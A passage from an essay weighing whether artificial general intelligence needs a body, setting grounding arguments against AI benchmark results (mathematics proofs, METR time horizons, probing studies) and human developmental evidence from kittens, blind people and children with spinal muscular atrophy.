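1. An agent with all four traits is intelligent.
2. Motivation requires grounding, because an agent must rank some situations above others, and symbols alone contain no ranking. It does not require a body, because the goals can lie in a digital environment.
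3. Prediction requires neither grounding nor a body. LLMs predict language well enough to pass a Turing test.
4. Understanding causes requires an agent to act and observe the results in an environment with consistent rules. That environment can be digital.
5. Learning from experience requires a way to tell good outcomes from bad and a way to get more of the good ones. Programs have done both without a body, for example in chess and Go.
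6. So intelligence requires grounding but not a body.

The premise about learning has the most evidence behind it, though one of Ma and Narayanan's examples doesn't fit. They list predicting protein structures among the achievements of agents that learn by trial and error. AlphaFold, the program they cite, had no body, but it learned mostly from structures that scientists had worked out through a great deal of physical work in laboratories.

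The grounding that these premises establish also falls short of what Harnad wanted. A Go program gets feedback about stones on a board, and a software agent gets feedback about files and web pages, but neither can learn from that feedback what "horse" or "heavy" means. The argument may show that an agent can be intelligent in a digital world, but not that it would understand most of the words in an ordinary dictionary. Ma and Narayanan reply that recordings can teach a system about the physical world, and that programs have learned about gravity from images. But they concede that a body may be the only *practical* way to acquire physical intuition. This matters for forecasts, because a method that is possible but impractical will not produce AGI soon.

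In the thought experiment, an LLM agent with a cooperative human helper runs on a server, keeps notes in files and writes its own software tools. The human gives it the goal of earning a certain amount of money by a deadline. The agent reviews its tools and decides to sell bug fixes, data processing and small programs. It finds websites where it can offer them, compares what each kind of work earns, and puts more effort into whichever earns the most. When it has to transfer money or prove that it isn't a robot, it tells the human what to do.

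This is a believable picture of intelligent work without a body, and today's software agents already do parts of it. Ma and Narayanan assert, but do not show, that an agent could do all of it and do any task as well as the human. They also assume unlimited computing power and energy. The human contributes no ideas but does have eyes and hands, which the agent would rely on constantly if it took up a business that sold furniture. The example is good evidence that the agent doesn't need *its own* body to do online work, but weaker evidence about what happens when nobody involved can touch anything.

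### A moderate case for the body

In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Subhomoy Bakshi, who works at a law firm in New Delhi, lists 23 requirements for general intelligence. Symbol grounding and embodiment are separate entries, as are causal reasoning and cultural transmission, the passing of knowledge between generations. He argues that meeting one requirement does not bring a system closer to meeting the others. If he is right, a robot whose words all connected to things might still be far from AGI.

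Bakshi's case for embodiment draws on the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson, who argue that people build abstract concepts out of bodily experience. For example, we talk of "grasping" an idea and think of time as movement through space. Bakshi points out that robots controlled by current AI models develop in the opposite order from children. The models first learn what "cup" and "gently" mean from text and pictures on the web, and only then learn to move an arm. The difference is real, but it is an objection only if the order affects what the system can eventually do, and the etymology of "grasp" doesn't show that a person must have grasped objects to follow an argument.

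Bakshi argues only that a body provides mental structures that a system can't get from language alone. He writes that the strong claim, that a system without a body cannot achieve general intelligence, "goes beyond the available evidence".

This is hard to reconcile with his method, which lists only what any general intelligence would need, not what humans happen to have. If the evidence doesn't show that general intelligence needs a body, it doesn't show that embodiment belongs on the list. His moderate view also compares bodies with *text*, which leaves open whether video, simulation or software environments could provide the same structures.

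### Does a lack of meaning limit what a system can do?

Searle accepts that a system can perform well without understanding. The Chinese Room depends on this, because the man's answers have to be as good as a native speaker's. Searle also says he has no objection to "weak AI", the use of computers as tools for studying the mind. He therefore gives no reason to expect a limit on how well programs can converse.

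Harnad noted that, in principle, grounding is a problem only for people who want to model the mind, not for AI in general. If ungrounded symbols produced all the performance that engineers wanted, they would have no reason to demand meaning as well. In practice, he suspected that grounding would improve performance, especially in robotics and machine vision, and he blamed its absence for the strange mistakes of the programs of his day. A program might describe a scene well, for example, but not "know" that a telephone still exists after someone hangs up and leaves the room.

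Bender and Koller argue that a system trained only on text would fail a sufficiently sensitive test, because it can't connect what it writes to the world. But they make one exception, for programs that learn to translate from separate collections of text in two languages, without any translated examples. If these programs became as accurate as those that learn from translations, Bender and Koller would conclude that accurate translation doesn't require understanding.

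It is reasonable to say that a model can do one task without understanding it. But someone could say the same about arithmetic when a model learns to add, and then about programming, legal advice and engineering. They would end up agreeing with Searle that a system can do all these jobs without understanding anything, and its lack of understanding would no longer give them a reason to expect it to fail.

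Ma and Narayanan also deny the separation. They think a program that only manipulates symbols can imitate what it has seen but can't generalise beyond it. However, they allow software to provide the grounding, so their view gives no reason to expect systems without bodies to fall short. Bakshi comes closest to defending the fifth step as it stands. He argues that systems built on text statistics fail systematically at tasks that require reference to the real world, although he accepts that training on images and other data might correct these failures.

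The argument is valid only if "understanding" means the same thing throughout, and it is difficult to find a meaning that works. If understanding is what the man in the Chinese Room lacks while giving perfect answers, then we can't infer from its absence how well a system will perform. If it is the ability to use words correctly in new situations, then its absence does affect performance, but we can find out whether a system has it only by testing the system. Bender and Koller's catapult would be a fair test. A model could design one that nobody has described, and a person with rope and coconuts could build it and see whether it throws.

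## How far have models without bodies come?

Only tests can show whether a system uses words well enough to do people's work, and models without bodies have now taken many. Some, such as mathematics tests, involve nothing physical and show how much a model can do by reasoning alone. Others cover colours, places and rolling balls, and show how much a model has learned about the physical world without ever acting in it.

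### Mathematics

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, each with a definite answer that a computer can check. When Epoch launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* listed scores of 97.6% for the new model and 87.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Epoch then declared the tier saturated.

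The two scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026, Epoch replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The errors explain little of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a model that solved 5% of the full set would have solved less than 10% of the rest.

Problems that nobody has solved are a harder test than benchmarks, whose answers are already known. An early claim of success on such problems was wrong. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had actually found existing papers that the keeper of the problem list had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*.

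Real results followed within a year. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* dates the first to May 2026, when OpenAI announced that an LLM had resolved a fairly well-known Erdős problem about distances between points. In September the company announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of seven problems with a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. In October it released 722 manuscripts at once. Boursorama's *Un modèle mystérieux d'OpenAI réalise des avancées en mathématiques* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 open problems and that the manuscripts fell into 372 families of results, fewer than one for every ten problems. Roberts's *'Breathtaking', 'devastating'* reports that some of the papers later needed correction or withdrawal.

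On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. The hypothesis is that all the important zeros of the zeta function (the points where it equals zero) lie on a single line in the plane of its inputs. Their positions determine how far the number of primes below a given value can differ from mathematicians' estimates.

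Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for mathematical arguments. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. The kernel could contain a bug, but programmers have written several versions of it in different languages, and the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains.

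A successful check shows only that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, so someone must also confirm that this statement is the Riemann hypothesis. The Lean and Mathlib communities did this the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained an expert-vetted statement of the hypothesis, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Several proof checkers then accepted the proof. Rubinstein ran his own checks at the University of Waterloo and found that the theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

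So The Economist was too cautious when it wrote, in *Robots will have a staggering economic impact*, that LLMs "may have helped" to prove the hypothesis. The article contrasts the proof with robots that still struggle to fold a bedsheet.

People do not yet understand the proof well. Anthropic staff and Claude cut it to about 76,000 lines within a week, and that version also passed Rubinstein's checks. But his 265-page guide for human readers still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation but does not derive one essential bound. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the Clay Institute will not consider awarding its prize until at least two years after publication, and only if mathematicians generally accept the proof.

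### What the mathematics refutes

These results refute the idea that abstract reasoning stalls without a body. Models learn mathematics from text and by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, and neither method requires a body. This fits Turing's suggestion that a brain without a body could study mathematics.

Someone who thinks AGI needs a body could object that Claude did not work alone. Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*. Claude then supplied key steps, including the length of a crucial chain of transformations, and Alpöge wrote that it had "far outpaced" him near the end. Alpöge still contributed much more than the human helper in Ma and Narayanan's thought experiment, who has no ideas. The proof is better evidence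 of what a model can add to a mathematician's work than of what it can do alone.

A deeper objection is that the model's concepts came from people with bodies. If Lakoff and Johnson are right that people build abstract ideas out of bodily experience, then the mathematics Claude learned from already reflected that experience. This may be true, but it is no reason to build a robot if a model can get the benefit of bodily experience by reading what people wrote.

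The results are much weaker evidence about abilities other than mathematics. Mathematics suits a system on a server unusually well because the system can check its own work thousands of times an hour, and nothing outside the computer affects whether a proof is valid. Mathematics counts for only a tenth of the score in Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI. Understanding AI raises the possibility that the intelligence the Riemann hypothesis required does not extend far beyond mathematics and code, so models could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

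The proof also came much earlier than people expected. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had suggested "maybe 2050" about five weeks before, and forecasters on Metaculus had predicted about 2035, as Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). These misses are a reason to distrust confident claims about what models can't learn from data they already have, though neither forecast was about bodies.

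### Longer and messier work

The *Epoch Capabilities Index* is a broader measure that combines many benchmarks into a single scale, so that researchers can compare models tested on different benchmarks. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, Claude Fable 5.2 set the record in November 2026 with a score of 174. The previous best was Astra's 169, and GPT-4 scored about 126 in 2023. The new score was above the trend since late 2024, when companies began to release models that reason at length before they answer, though Bogaart and colleagues caution that it is a single data point.

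A single overall score hides considerable variation between skills. An earlier edition of the index put Astra at 166 overall. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra scored 170 for mathematics in that edition and 164 for software engineering, where it was three points behind Claude Fable 5.1.

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task a model can complete. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, has models attempt the same ones, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which it calls the model's 50% time horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the model itself takes. In METR's table of January 2026, the horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and about three and a half hours for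 GPT-5. METR (2026) estimated that horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023.

By the spring of 2026, the test had too few long tasks to measure the best models accurately, so METR called any horizon above 16 hours unreliable. The estimates had also become sensitive to small choices in the analysis. When METR corrected one error in its statistical model, the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of earlier models changed less.

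METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). The best models can do tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can do doubles about every 3.6 months, according to a report in The Information cited in Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. Models did worse on tasks that called for judgement. METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

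The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that even the ordinary horizons overstate what models do at work. Benchmarks need tasks that a computer can mark, and these tend to be tidier than real ones. He points to OpenAI's figures on its own research tasks, where the length of task that models complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than it would have on METR's trend.

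These weaknesses are serious for anyone who expects AGI soon, but they are not the ones the embodiment argument would lead one to expect. Designing a test and judging a philosophical argument are desk work with no physical content. The tasks models do badly are mostly ones where success is slow or hard to confirm, which makes it difficult to train models on them by trial and error, and a robot body would not make a philosophical argument easier to grade. Someone could still argue that good judgement comes from living in the world, but they would need to explain why lacking that experience harms a model's ability to design a software test and not its ability to prove a theorem.

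### Looking inside the network

A model's answers and its internal states both provide evidence of what it has learned about the physical world. When a network processes the word "Paris", it represents the word as a list of numbers, called a vector, and transforms that vector many times before producing any output. Researchers use simple formulas, called probes, to try to recover a fact from one of these vectors.

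To find out whether a model has information about latitude, for example, researchers feed it the names of many cities and record the list of numbers, h₁ to hₙ, that each name produces. They then choose weights w₁ to wₙ and a constant b so that

latitude ≈ w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

comes as close as possible to the truth for most of the cities. Finally they apply the same formula to cities they had set aside. If it predicts those latitudes well, the information was already in the network in a form that a weighted sum can extract. The formula has to stay simple, because a powerful probe could learn so much geography during its own training that its success would reveal little about the model.

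In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) compared how similar colours look to people, as measured in a standard colour space, with how close the words for those colours are inside language models trained only on text. The two corresponded significantly, and the match was better for warm colours than for cool ones. The models had therefore learned something from text alone about which colours look alike, for example that orange looks more like red than like blue.

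Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, used prompts instead of a probe. They drew small grids in text, with one cell marked, and gave the model a few examples that paired the mark's position with a word such as "left". They then tested it on related words missing from the examples, such as "right". Small models struggled, but the largest version of GPT-3 often succeeded. To check that it had not simply memorised similar grids, they rotated the world so that every direction word pointed somewhere new but the relations among the words stayed the same. The model still coped with the rotated worlds, and did worse when they scrambled the words at random. It seems to have learned from text how directions relate to one another, and to have needed only a few examples to connect that structure to a particular grid.

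The best-known probes are Gurnee and Tegmark's, in *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023). They gave Meta's Llama 2 models the names of places, historical figures, artworks and news headlines, and trained linear probes to recover coordinates and dates. The recovered coordinates formed a recognisable map of the world, but they were much less accurate for locations within New York City. The probes also did worse when Gurnee and Tegmark held out a whole country or state instead of scattered places, which suggests that some of the map's precision came from fitting the probe.

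Text contains a map because people write about neighbouring towns together. In 2009 the psychologists Max Louwerse and Rolf Zwaan showed that the statistics of newspaper text were enough to estimate roughly where large American cities lie. This matters for the argument from meaning, whose first step is that a model trained on text learns only how symbols go together with other symbols. That may be true, but those patterns reflect the layout of the world closely enough for a model to recover part of it.

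A probe can show that information is present in a model without showing that the model uses it. All these models are also old, and representing where cities are is very different from representing how a drawer sticks.

### Where text falls short

The main evidence on the other side comes from *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025). The study compared models with people on about 4,442 words, using two existing collections of human ratings, one from 829 people and the other from about 3,500. Some of the ratings have little to do with the senses, such as how pleasant or emotionally arousing a word is. Others record how strongly people experience what a word refers to through sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell or sensations inside the body, or through actions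 of the hand, foot, mouth, head or torso.

Xu and colleagues asked models including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same questions. The models' ratings were most similar to people's on non-sensory features, less similar on sensory ones, and least similar on motor ones. Models trained on images as well as text came closer to people's ratings on features related to vision.

Someone who believes in embodiment would predict this order, and it comes from a large and careful comparison. It is less clear how much the result supports the claim that AGI needs a body. The improvement from images came without a body, which suggests that the gap partly reflects missing data, although the models differed in other ways that may explain some of the improvement. A body should help most with movement, but video also contains a great deal of movement, and the study did not test models that had learned from large amounts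 of video.

The ratings also measure agreement with human experience, which is different from competence. A model has no feet, so it can only guess how far people would say they experience "dance" through theirs. A poor guess may show that the model does not know what dancing feels like, but it might still choreograph well or correctly judge whether a stage could bear the dancers' weight.

### Questions about space and physics

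Tests with right and wrong answers come closer to measuring competence. In *Thinking in Space*, Yang and colleagues (2024) took 288 existing videos of indoor scenes and wrote more than 5,000 questions about them, such as how far apart two pieces of furniture are or which way to turn to reach the door. People averaged 79%, while the best model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored about 45%. The gap was widest on questions about how a room is laid out, which people found easy, and much narrower on estimates of size and distance in metres, which people also find hard.

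Some of the same researchers then tried to close the gap with training data. In *Cambrian-S* (2025), they trained a model on several hundred thousand examples of spatial questions about videos and images, and its score on the same test rose by about 30 percentage points. It still did poorly on a harder test that required keeping track of places and objects through very long videos. No robot took part in the training, though people carried cameras around many of the rooms to film them.

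Models did worse on intuitive physics. *IntPhys 2* (2025), by Bordes and colleagues at Meta, shows videos in which objects either behave normally or do something impossible, such as vanishing behind a screen or passing through a solid wall. People could almost always tell which was which, but most models did no better than chance in complex scenes. Since these systems can recite the laws of motion, the result suggests that describing physics in words and noticing a violation of it on screen are fairly separate abilities.

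These models are all several generations old, and newer models have tended to overcome failures of this kind. The Visual Physics Comprehension Test shows a drawing of a ball above some ramps, and the task is to predict which of three buckets the ball will land in. People find this trivial. Models scored close to chance at the start of 2025, but before the end of that year the best got most of the drawings right.

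Engineering drawings matter more for desk work, because a model that misreads them would fail at a job that involves no movement. On BenchCAD, a benchmark for computer-aided design, OpenAI reports 95.9% for Astra and 83.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company chose which results to publish, and a high score on a design benchmark does not guarantee that a mechanism will work when built. Still, if a model needed a body to reason well about shapes, it should have done poorly on a test like this one.

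### LeCun's table

In January 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave an unusually specific example on Lex Fridman's podcast of something he thought text could not teach. If someone puts an object on a table and pushes the table, a person knows that the object will obviously move too. LeCun believed that no text explains this, and that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would therefore never learn it.

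The prediction failed quickly. By early 2023, the text-only version of ChatGPT based on GPT-3.5 could answer the question correctly. Current models answer it easily and usually add that the object may slide or stay behind if the push is sudden.

LeCun's remarks are now part of the text that models learn from, so the exact question has become a poor test. A better test changes the details, such as making the object a marble or a full glass of water, or putting the table in the dining car of a braking train. Models now handle ordinary variations like these in words, which would be hard to explain if they had only memorised one answer.

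LeCun was wrong about what people write down. Hardly anyone states the rule about tables, but people do write about plates that slide off trays, furniture removals, earthquakes and friction, and a model can combine what it learns from all of them. The broader worry behind his example is easier to defend. Some physical knowledge, such as how a jar lid feels just before it gives, may be so hard to put into words that little of it is written down. But LeCun proposed to address the limits of text by having machines learn from video as well, and they don't need bodies to do that.

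## How much do humans learn through their bodies?

The simplest argument for giving a machine a body is that humans, the only undisputed example of general intelligence, all have one. How strong this argument is depends on what people learn through their bodies. The best evidence comes from people and animals that grew up without some of the usual bodily experience.

### Every known mind came with a body

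*NeuroAI and Beyond*, which grew out of a workshop of neuroscientists and AI researchers, draws on evolution to support this existence argument. It treats intelligence broadly, as adaptive behaviour that lets an organism learn, survive and reproduce in a complex, changing environment. Octopuses, dolphins and chimpanzees are intelligent in this sense, and there is no sharp break between their more complex behaviour and ours. Intelligence therefore seems to have begun long before language, in animals that had to feed themselves and avoid being eaten.

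Efimov, Dubrovsky and Matveev, in *What's Stopping Us Achieving Artificial General Intelligence?*, point out that minds evolved only in organisms that actively move around, which is why animals have them and plants don't. Plants have bodies too, so this evidence suggests that the important factor is movement. The sea squirt, for example, has a simple brain while it swims as a larva, but absorbs most of it after attaching itself to a rock for life.

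However, natural selection can explain this pattern even if intelligence does not require a body. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, and it gives no reproductive advantage to an organism that cannot act on what it learns. A language model does not have to find its own energy, because companies run it to provide answers that people want. Chess, for example, does not require a body, although everything that could play it before the twentieth century had one.

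The existence argument does show that one route to general intelligence works. Human brains evolved together with human bodies, and children develop by using both, so copying that route may be a sensible research strategy. This need not involve robots, because *NeuroAI and Beyond* defines embodied systems to include simulated ones. The computer scientist Christopher Kanan, one of the workshop's participants, thinks "AGI" has come to cover two goals: software that does most economically valuable work, and AI that thinks as people do. He lists "some form of embodiment" as a requirement only for the second.

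### LeCun's calculation

Yann LeCun argues from childhood instead of evolution, and he puts a number on it. Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, records the steps. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or eleven hours a day. The optic nerve, which connects the eye to the brain, has about a million fibres per eye, and each carries about one byte per second. So a child's eyes have sent the brain

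16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds per hour × 2,000,000 fibres × 1 byte per fibre per second ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes.

TeamDay's *Yann LeCun on AMI, World Models, and Why LLMs Aren't Enough* puts the text that an LLM learns from at 30 trillion tokens (the words and word fragments that models process), or roughly 10¹⁴ bytes. A person would need about 400,000 years to read it all, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*. Despite that article's title, these figures make the amount of data about equal for the child and the LLM.

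The result depends heavily on the assumed rate. In early 2024 LeCun assumed ten bytes per fibre per second and counted only about a fifth as much text, so the child came out about fifty times ahead. The lower rate is closer to what biologists have found. In 2006 Kristin Koch and colleagues recorded signals from guinea-pig retinas and estimated that a human eye sends about ten million bits per second, a little over a megabyte. The AI researcher François Chollet has estimated that the whole visual system actually takes in less than one megabyte of information per second. The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister instead estimated the rate at which people make choices and act on them, and arrived at about ten *bits* per second.

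| Assumed rate | Total by age four | Compared with 10¹⁴ bytes of text |
|---|---|---|
| 20 megabytes per second (LeCun, 2024) | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes | about 12 times as much |
| 2 megabytes per second (LeCun, 2026) | 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes | about the same |
| 1 megabyte per second (Chollet's upper limit) | 5.8 × 10¹³ bytes | a little over half |
| 10 bits per second (Zheng and Meister) | 7 × 10⁷ bytes | less than a millionth |

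Much of the gap between these rates comes from redundancy. A wall looks almost the same from one second to the next, and each point on it looks like its neighbours, so a computer can compress video enormously. Text is also repetitive, though less so, and a fair comparison would compress both. Even then, bytes would be a poor measure of learning, since a child staring at the ceiling receives as many as one watching her father cook. The Next Web accepts that visual data are redundant but adds that they are dense with information about how the world works.

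LeCun uses the calculation to argue for learning from video, which is the basis of his new company's research. The calculation does little to support the claim that AGI needs a body, because it includes only visual data. A model could receive a childhood's worth of that data without moving. At two megabytes per second, 10¹⁴ bytes is about 15,000 hours of video, and TeamDay notes that people upload that much to YouTube every half-hour.

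Infants also act on the world. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun describes how babies learn about gravity. Most six-month-olds haven't yet worked out that every unsupported object falls, but ten-month-olds have. In between, a baby in a high chair will throw one toy after another on the floor and watch it land, and a helium balloon fascinates her because it breaks the rule. Her throwing looks like an experiment, but she has also spent months watching other people drop things, and we can't tell from the timing alone whether she learned by throwing or by watching.

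Blind children are a more serious problem for the calculation. A child born without any sight receives no useful visual data, yet blindness by itself does not prevent normal intelligence. The amount of language children hear cannot explain this either, because they hear at most some tens of millions of words in their first four years, while a model trains on hundreds of thousands of times as many. Children therefore learn far more efficiently than LLMs, and the amount of data they receive through their eyes cannot be the whole reason. Touch, movement, the company of other people or the brain they are born with could still explain it.

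### The kitten in the basket

The best-known evidence for the role of movement in learning comes from a 1963 experiment by the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein. They raised ten pairs of kittens in the dark and, once the kittens were strong enough, put each pair on a small carousel in a lit room for three hours a day. One kitten could walk around, and as it did, bars and pulleys moved the other, which rode in a basket that kept it from walking. The two kittens therefore saw much the same things, but only the walking kitten caused the changes in what it saw.

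Held and Hein then placed the kittens between a shallow step and what looked like a steep drop, covered with glass for safety. The kittens that had walked chose the shallow side, while the ones that had ridden showed no sign of telling the two apart. The riders also did not stretch out their paws as they approached a surface or blink at an approaching object. Held and Hein concluded that an animal must produce its own movements to learn to guide its behaviour by sight.

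In a 1970 follow-up, Hein and his colleagues tested whether the riders had become too timid to react. They covered one of a kitten's eyes while it walked and the other while it rode. The same kitten later avoided the drop when it used the eye that had been open during walking, but not when it used the other. General timidity cannot explain this, because it would have affected the kitten's behavior with either eye.

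Other researchers had trouble reproducing the original result, and in 1988 Richard Walk and colleagues suggested that the riders had just been bored. In their experiment, some kittens that couldn't walk watched toy cars race around a track, while others could move a go-cart by lifting their heads to press a switch. Both groups learned to recognise the drop, but kittens that had the same amount of light and nothing to hold their attention did not. This suggests that attention matters more than walking. But the kittens could still move their heads and eyes, so the experiment does not show that a completely passive animal can learn to see depth.

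Held's experiments on human adults had a similar history. In one, people looked at their own hand through a prism that shifted everything to one side, and tried to mark the corners of a square. They learned to correct for the shift if they moved the hand themselves, but not if an experimenter moved it. In another, people wearing prisms adapted when they walked but not when they rode in a wheelchair, whether someone pushed them or they drove it themselves. Several other laboratories then found that people could adapt through passive movement, and some found that they could adapt without moving at all. By the late 1970s most researchers thought that moving oneself helps people adapt but is not essential.

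All these experiments tested how well an animal or a person could steer a body by sight. They give reason to doubt that a model trained on video could control a robot immediately, because the model, like the kittens carried in the basket, has seen movement it didn't control. They are much weaker evidence about whether it could understand a mechanism or plan a building. The kittens that rode also recovered quickly, passing the tests after two days of running around freely in the light, although the 1970 study found that kittens that had ridden first needed more practice to learn a simple paw movement than kittens that had always walked.

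What infants learn by moving also seems quite narrow. The psychologist Karen Adolph found that babies who learned to avoid a dangerous drop when crawling do not automatically avoid it once they start to walk. They must relearn what is safe because the same edge looks and feels different when they are upright. If experience with a body does not carry over from crawling to walking, it is unlikely to be the main source of abilities as general as reasoning.

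### What blind people know about colour

Philosophers have long used blindness to ask what a person can learn only through the senses. One common intuition is that a blind person might learn the isolated fact that marigolds are yellow but would lack any deeper understanding of colour. The neuroscientist Marina Bedny traces this intuition back to John Locke (National Eye Institute, 2021).

Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021), in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, compared what 20 sighted adults and 20 adults blind from birth understood about colour. The blind participants were less likely to know isolated facts, such as that bananas are yellow, but they reasoned about colour just as well. Asked how likely two bananas or two cars were to be the same colour, both groups thought that natural things of one kind would usually match and that manufactured things might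 not. The groups also made similar judgements about objects they had never heard of, and the blind participants gave detailed, coherent explanations of why things have the colours they do.

This is almost the reverse of what Locke's intuition predicts. Rote learning from sighted people's remarks doesn't easily explain it either, because blind people would then learn the isolated facts first. They seem to have worked out from conversation what colour is for and what causes it. Even small children can do some of this. In the 1980s the psychologists Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied a blind four-year-old called Kelli, who knew that colour belongs to physical objects and that people can perceive it only with their eyes.

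Blind people also know a lot about what animals look like. In an earlier study that Inverse reported, Kim and other researchers asked 20 blind and 20 sighted adults to rank animals by size and height, sort them by shape, skin texture and colour, and pick the odd one out. The blind and sighted adults mostly did equally well.

These results fit the finding that language models trained only on text learn something about which colours look alike. Both suggest that language carries a lot of information about appearance, and that a learner can infer things from it that nobody has stated. But a blind adult has stroked a cat, peeled a banana and walked around a parked car. She may understand "the same shape" through her hands, and use that to make sense of what people tell her about looks. The studies therefore show that people can learn about appearance without sight, but not that they could do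 so without a body.

### Children who can barely move

Spinal muscular atrophy is an inherited disease in which the nerve cells that control the muscles die. Children with the intermediate form can usually sit but never walk unaided, and many never crawl. They can see, hear and feel, so researchers can study their development to test how much children learn by moving around.

Children seem to learn very little of their language through their bodies. In 2002 Jens Sieratzki and Bencie Woll collected parents' reports on the words and grammar of toddlers with spinal muscular atrophy, a disease that weakens the muscles. The toddlers were, if anything, ahead of other children their age. Sieratzki and Woll suggested that the children might be using language to make up for their lack of mobility. A toddler who cannot fetch a ball has a strong reason to learn to ask for it. Parents' reports are not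 the most reliable measure, but they seem unlikely to hide a serious delay in learning to speak.

Spatial understanding is a harder test, because it is the ability most likely to depend on moving around. The psychologists James Rivière and Roger Lécuyer hid toys and asked toddlers to find them. Toddlers with spinal muscular atrophy did as well as healthy ones, and in one game they did better. The healthy toddlers tended to grab at the wrong hiding place before thinking, while those with atrophy, whose arms were weaker, reached more slowly. In a later experiment, healthy toddlers did better when they wore small weights on their arms.

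The evidence is less clear for the most severe form of the disease, in which some children can move little more than their eyes. In a small Brazilian study from 2017, these children answered by looking at a screen, and were worse than healthy children at matching pairs of items. Their lack of movement may be the cause. But many of them also depend on a ventilator, spend long periods in hospital and miss much of the schooling and play that other children get, so the effects are hard to separate.

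Even these children have some control over what they experience, as did the kittens that could steer a go-cart with their heads. The children choose where to look, and they can influence the people who bring them toys and carry them from room to room. A child evidently doesn't need much control over the world to learn from it, but none of these studies tested a child with no control at all.

### The students from Zagorsk

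People who want to know how little a mind can manage with often consider those who are both deaf and blind, because blindness or paralysis alone leaves other senses and abilities intact. In 2021 Blaise Agüera y Arcas, an AI researcher at Google, used the successful education of deaf-blind children in an argument about language models. As Efimov and colleagues summarise his view, language can compensate for weak or missing senses because it gives a person access to everything a culture has perceived and thought. If language can do this for a deaf-blind child, it might also do it for a machine.

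The Soviet Union once made much stronger claims about such children. Four deaf-blind students from a boarding school at Zagorsk, near Moscow, entered the psychology faculty of Moscow State University in the 1970s. All four graduated, and two later defended dissertations. According to the official account, they had been deaf and blind from birth and had started with no language or conscious thought. Some Soviet philosophers took this as proof that upbringing creates a person's entire mind and that heredity contributes nothing.

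Efimov and colleagues write that this account was false, and that all four students had lost their sight and hearing after learning to speak. Two could still hear a little, and the other two could see well enough to travel around the city by public transport. Dubrovsky, one of the three authors, led the criticism at the time, so this version comes from a participant in the dispute. If it is right, the students' achievements are still impressive, but they are evidence about educating people who have lost their sight and hearing, not about minds that developed from language alone.

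Helen Keller, Turing's example, is a better case, because she lost her sight and hearing at nineteen months. But she too had more than language. In her reply to Agüera y Arcas, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell read Keller's own writing as evidence that understanding language requires senses and a body. Efimov and colleagues agree, and add that deaf-blind children always communicate by gesture and touch before they learn words, and keep using gestures afterwards.

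That is a good reply to the claim that deaf-blind people learned from language alone, but it is less convincing as an argument that machines need a body. A deaf-blind child has to learn words by touch because she has no other way to receive them, whereas a computer can receive text directly. Gesture may come first because of how children get access to language, more than because of what they need in order to understand it.

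### Madeleine

A woman whom the neurologist Oliver Sacks called Madeleine became the test case in a long argument between AI researchers and their critics. Sacks described her in *The Man Who Mistook His Wife for a Hat* (1985). She was sixty, blind from birth, and had cerebral palsy. Her family had looked after her all her life. She had never used her hands, even to feed herself, and she couldn't read Braille, so other people had read to her. Sacks found her eloquent, witty and very well read, though he had expected her to be intellectually disabled.

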